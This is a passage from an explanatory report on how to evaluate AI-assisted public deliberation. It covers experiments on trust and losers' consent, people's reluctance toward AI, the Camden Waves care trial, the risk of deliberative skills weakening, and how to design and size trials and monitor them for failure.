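Participants who saw the visualisation also thought the others were more rational and more worthy of respect. They did not become reliably more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them, and one said in a follow-up interview that such a conversation might not end well. Some said their views had shifted, but measured support for the policies barely changed. This doesn't mean the visualisation failed, since people can accept a decision they still think is wrong.

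Willingness to abide by the decision is the outcome closest to losers' consent, and the evidence of an effect on it is weaker than for trust (p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The AI interview made people feel more heard (by 0.51 standard deviations) and feel that they had learned more about the topic (by 0.47), but it had no significant effect on most other outcomes.

The two features also worked less well together. In the researchers' statistical model, the effects in the table apply to people who had no interview. For people who did, the effect on trust is 0.53 lower and the effect on learning is 0.72 lower, which leaves about 0.18 and 0.21. With so few participants, either effect could be zero. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The 200 residents in the transport case have all contributed, so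 they are more like the interviewed group, and the city shouldn't expect the large effects in the table.

The experiment also shows why perceived legitimacy can't replace actual legitimacy. People trusted the process more after seeing a map that the researchers had arranged to match a fixed result. Some participants doubted the percentages until they heard their own recording and concluded that the profiles were genuine. They were, but the selection didn't represent the group fairly. A city could also win trust with a biased selection of real residents, so it needs the source links and the auditor even if its survey results are excellent.

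### What a study without real stakes can show

Random assignment gives good evidence that the visualisation caused the difference in people's immediate answers. It doesn't show which part of the visualisation mattered, because participants got the map, the life stories and the voices together. The comparison was also weak, because people who got neither feature saw little more than the proposal and the result. Some of them said afterwards that they wanted percentages and reasons. A one-page explanation might have won some of the same trust for much less money.

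The larger limitation is that participants had no material stake in the decision. They earned $10 an hour whatever the outcome, and their own wages stayed the same. A resident who still can't board her bus next year because of a decision has a much stronger reason to reject it, and must live with it for as long as the contract lasts. The participants had also agreed in advance to share their recordings with strangers, which some residents would refuse. Since every participant was on the losing side, the experiment can't show how winners would respond.

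An online study is therefore a sensible way to discard designs that fail even under easy conditions. To measure losers' consent in the transport case, the city should survey residents on the losing side one week after the vote and again six months later. It should also record what they do, such as whether they appeal the decision or take part in the next consultation.

### Whether AI keeps people away

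A satisfaction survey of participants misses the people who stayed away. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested whether just mentioning AI puts people off. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people chosen to match the German adult population in age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks from a list of 12, including summarising, fact-checking, translating and selecting balanced participants. Three of the six were randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good the deliberation would be.

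Respondents were less willing to take part when AI did the task, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. The difference was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits for society. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide because it doesn't follow the familiar differences in education or social background. A city that recruits a representative mix of ages and incomes could still end up with too few people who distrust AI.

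The experiment measured reactions to a description, so it doesn't show how many people would stay away or how they would feel after using a good tool. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025. But the result fits older evidence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people considered AI in public administration less legitimate than human decision-makers. They objected less when AI supported a human decision and consistently rejected decisions by AI alone. Keeping the tool advisory should help, though it may not remove the distrust.

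Lower turnout can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a consultation without AI attracts 200 people, of whom 60 per cent feel heard. The city adds AI, 60 sceptics stay away, and 75 per cent of the remaining 140 feel heard. The percentage has risen, but the number of people who feel heard has fallen from 120 to 105. The city should count how many people it invited, how many started and how many finished. A short question on the invitation about attitudes to AI would show whether the sceptics are leaving. The city should also let people take part by dealing only with staff, and tell them whether software will still process their answers.

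### The Waves trial in Camden

Field trials can show what happens when residents have a real interest in the subject. One of the most fully documented is Waves, a €1 million programme led by the British think tank Demos and funded by Google.org. Its first trial, on adult social care, ran in the London borough of Camden from September 2025 to March 2026. The method alternates between short online contributions from many residents and longer discussions in a small panel. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports how each phase went.

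| Phase | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,200 residents | Wrote what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care |
| 2 | 41 of 50 invited residents | Heard from experts, ranked ten priorities and proposed 71 actions |
| 3 | More than 550 residents | Commented on a summary of the findings so far |
| 4 | 30 of the 41 | Agreed what to expect of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and the government |

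In the first phase of the trial, 59 per cent of participants had never been involved in a council decision, but 67 per cent were women and only 29 per cent men. In the final phase, each set of expectations won between 83 and 97 per cent support, above the panel's 73 per cent threshold for consensus. All the panel members felt that they could give their opinions and that others took their views into account, and 93 per cent thought the outcome fairly reflected the discussion.

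These are good results for the procedure, but they provide little evidence about AI because the council used very little of it. Remesh, the survey platform in phases 1 and 3, can predict how residents would vote on each other's statements, but Camden discarded those predictions because the supplier had not resolved the council's technical questions. For phase 2, the project used PSi, an audio platform meant to let small groups run their own discussions. The council found it "not fit for our purpose", since people still had to help with facilitation and staff had to check the AI's analysis by hand. Hardly anyone used KnowMore, a chatbot that answered questions from a fixed set of documents. The panel held its final sessions on Zoom.

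The ranking of the 71 actions shows how software can produce a precise result from limited discussion. PSi split the ideas between groups, gave each round ten minutes and dropped the ideas with the fewest votes, so participants may never have discussed some of the ideas that lost. The top action was for the council to bring more care in-house. The council's impact report, *We Care* (2026), tells readers to treat the ranking as an early step, but the numbered list itself doesn't include that caution.

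Demos also tried discussions with and without a trained facilitator. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that groups without one struggled at first, and some sat in silence, but they improved with practice. Between 83 and 93 per cent of participants said they had opportunities to share their ideas in those sessions, but one participant noticed two others who hardly spoke and seemed nervous. A survey average can hide quiet members, so evaluators should also measure speaking time.

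The panel's survey also missed the 11 of 41 members who did not return for phase 4. Camden Council attributes their absence mainly to changes in their lives. But if all 11 had felt unheard, the share who felt heard would be 73 per cent rather than 100. The evaluation should have surveyed them too. There was also no comparison panel, so nobody can say whether an ordinary citizens' assembly would have done better. The delivery budget of £31,500 excluded the time of council and Demos staff, so it doesn't show that the method saved money.

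It is too early to measure the effect on policy. A report to the council's cabinet on 6 July 2026, also called *We Care* (2026), asked members to note the findings and sought no formal decision. The council plans to approve its next care strategy in 2027. Even then, the effect will be hard to identify, because the council was already doing most of what residents proposed. Evaluators can deal with this by recording the council's intentions before a consultation starts.

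According to the cabinet report, the council still prefers in-person or hybrid participation to fully digital methods. The report attributes the large turnout to outreach and trusted community groups, and notes that technology alone doesn't guarantee high turnout. A city that buys the software without paying for outreach should expect fewer participants.

### Whether people can still deliberate without the tool

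Residents and councillors get better at deliberating by doing it. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that a citizens' assembly is valuable partly because it exercises seven abilities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Vulnerability here means the willingness to share feelings, tolerate conflict and take other people's experiences seriously. If software does too much of the deliberating, the assembly may run more smoothly while its members learn less.

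AI can replace an ability or strengthen it. In the transport case, a chatbot that writes a polished argument for a resident does her reasoning for her, while one that asks what experience lies behind her view makes her do more of it herself. Similarly, a tool can give a group a finished summary of "what you said" or a rough draft to correct together. The same tool can replace or strengthen an ability, depending on how people use it. Translation, for example, may strengthen a resident's ability to take part when it lets her join a conversation she would otherwise miss.

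This argument isn't based on measurements of lost skill, and Chwalisz and colleagues list such measurement as future work. One of them runs Dembrane, the company behind the tool for live review of themes, so he has a commercial interest in the distinction, though the paper criticises many uses of AI. The groups in Camden that learned to run their own discussions suggest that practice matters, but nobody tested what they could do later.

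The city could test this by switching the tool off. Some groups would discuss three local issues with the software, while others would discuss the same issues with a human facilitator. All groups would then discuss a fourth issue, such as library opening hours, without help. Coders who don't know which groups had the software would score the recordings for reason-giving, respect and equal participation. If the software groups do worse in the fourth session, the tool may have weakened a skill or failed to develop it. An unassisted session before the first issue would help show which. The city could test the staff who write the summaries in the same way, since it relies on them when a draft fails.

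### A fair comparison

A trial needs to compare the tool with a realistic alternative. Zaghouani proposes three main versions of a deliberation, plus two that each lack one feature of the full design.

| Version | What participants get |
|---|---|
| Human | Trained moderators |
| AI alone | AI drafts, with no source links or veto |
| Full design | AI drafts with source links, a right to challenge them and human approval |
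| Full design without links | The same, but nobody can see the sources |
| Full design without challenges | The same, but nobody can contest the text |

The last two are ablations, in which the researchers remove one part to see what it contributed. If people trust the full design more than AI alone, the links, the challenges or the human approval could be responsible. If trust falls when the researchers remove only the right to challenge, that right probably contributes to the added trust. If nothing changes when they remove the links, a city with little money might not need to display them, though an auditor would still need the records behind them.

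A comparison between an AI facilitator and human moderators overstates the tool's advantage if the moderators are unskilled. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) compared four conditions in groups whose members held different pieces of information. Groups with a language model as facilitator shared an average of 2.9 more facts than groups with no facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human one. Human facilitators made no significant difference compared with no facilitator. Professional moderators with time to prepare might do better, so a buyer should ask how experienced the moderators in any such comparison were. Sharing more facts also doesn't guarantee a better choice. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* cites research in which facilitation by a language model did not reliably improve group performance.

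Both groups should also have the same budget. If the software costs the city £20,000, the comparison group should get £20,000 worth of moderators, interpreters and note-takers. Otherwise the trial may only show that spending more money helps.

Zaghouani recommends hiding from participants whether a human or an AI mediates, where possible, so that knowing can't affect their ratings. But a city that uses AI openly also needs to know how people react to the AI label. It could first compare the quality of unlabelled human and AI drafts, then run the trial with accurate labels. Anyone in an unlabelled test should consent beforehand to reading text that may come from either source, and learn afterwards which it was.

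The researchers should preregister the trial, which means publishing their hypotheses, main outcome and method of analysis before they collect any data. Comparing the full design with the four other versions on seven outcomes takes 28 tests. Even if all the versions performed equally well, and the tests were independent, there would be a 76 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 per cent level. A supplier could then advertise that result without reporting the others.

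### How many people a trial needs

Zaghouani calculates that 64 people per version are enough to detect a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations. The approximate formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists. With d at 0.5, n is about 63, and a small correction brings it to 64. Smaller effects need far more people. Halving d quadruples the number, which matters for ablations because removing one feature may have only a small effect.

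The calculation assumes that the participants are independent of each other. As in the matched-panel test, people who talk together are not, so six similar answers from one table contain less information than six answers from different tables. Statisticians describe this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if they all give the same answer. For groups of m people, the required number has to be multiplied by

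1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of six and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, so 64 people become 96.

| ρ | Multiplier | People per version | Groups of six per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 80 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 96 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 128 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 224 | 38 |
| 1 | 6 | 384 | 64 |

The last row applies when a group produces a single result, such as a joint decision. Córdova and colleagues analysed their hiring experiment this way, counting 46 groups per condition rather than 138 people. The odds of choosing the best candidate were 26 to 20 with a facilitator of either kind and 15 to 31 without one, giving an odds ratio of 2.69 (confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). Counting every member as a separate result would have narrowed the interval to roughly 1.65 to 4.39 and made the finding look much more certain than it was.

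Zaghouani recommends 150 people for each of the five versions, or 750 in total, and estimates the cost at $11,000 to $15,000 with participants from a platform such as Prolific. In groups of six, 150 people per version would be enough to detect a medium effect if ρ is 0.2. His second target is an effect of 0.4 standard deviations on how well the process retains diverse views. Detecting that would take 100 independent people per version, or 200 at the same ρ, so 150 would be too few.

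The transport city has 200 residents, enough for 33 groups of six. It could compare two versions with 16 groups each, provided ρ is no higher than 0.1, but it couldn't compare five. It also couldn't measure the effect on the 12 residents who argue for disability access, because only about six of them would be assigned to each version, so it should interview all 12 instead. Because the council votes only once, even a perfect trial among residents can't measure the tool's effect on the final decision. To measure that, several cities would have to run the same trial and pool their results.

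### Signs of failure in use

A tool can do well in a trial and then get worse as staff become busier and the novelty wears off. The city should therefore keep monitoring a few figures, though no single figure proves that the tool has failed.

**Nobody uses the challenge procedure.** Zaghouani proposes recording how many challenges people make, how long the answers take and whether all groups use the procedure equally. People who don't object may still disagree, so the city also needs to ask them why they didn't use the procedure. When Camden Council asked about its little-used chatbot, panel members variously said that they had no time, it didn't seem useful, they hadn't thought of it or they weren't confident with the interface. Each reason needs a different remedy. If ten residents say in a phone survey that the draft misses their point and none of them has filed a challenge, the procedure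 isn't working.

**The council adopts drafts unedited.** The drafts may need no changes, but the city can check the logs to see whether anyone opened the linked contributions before the vote. It can also run a yearly drill in which staff take an old consultation, remove one important request from the draft and ask councillors to review it. If nobody notices the omission, the human check isn't working, even if the minutes record a review. The drill must never use a live draft, and councillors should know that such drills take place.

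**Fewer people take part.** In Camden, participation fell from more than 1,200 people in the first phase to about 550 in the third, and half of the 1,123 people who opened the later survey didn't finish it. The council ran a smaller campaign for the later phase, so the software may not have caused the drop. The make-up of the group also matters. Between the two panel phases, the share of Asian members fell from 17 to 13 per cent and the share of Black members from 12 to 10 per cent. The panel was small, so these changes amount to only a few people, but a city that saw the same pattern in three consultations should investigate.

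The city should decide in advance how it will respond to each of these signs, and authorise someone outside the project team to suspend the tool. For example, if councillors miss the planted omission in the annual drill, the next consultation could go ahead without AI summaries, with each councillor reading a share of the contributions. If participation among disabled residents falls by a third, the city could bring back evening meetings before it spends more on software. Zaghouani considers such tools inappropriate wherever participants have no real influence on the outcome. A council that has ignored three consultations in a row should stop asking residents to contribute until it is willing to act on what they say.
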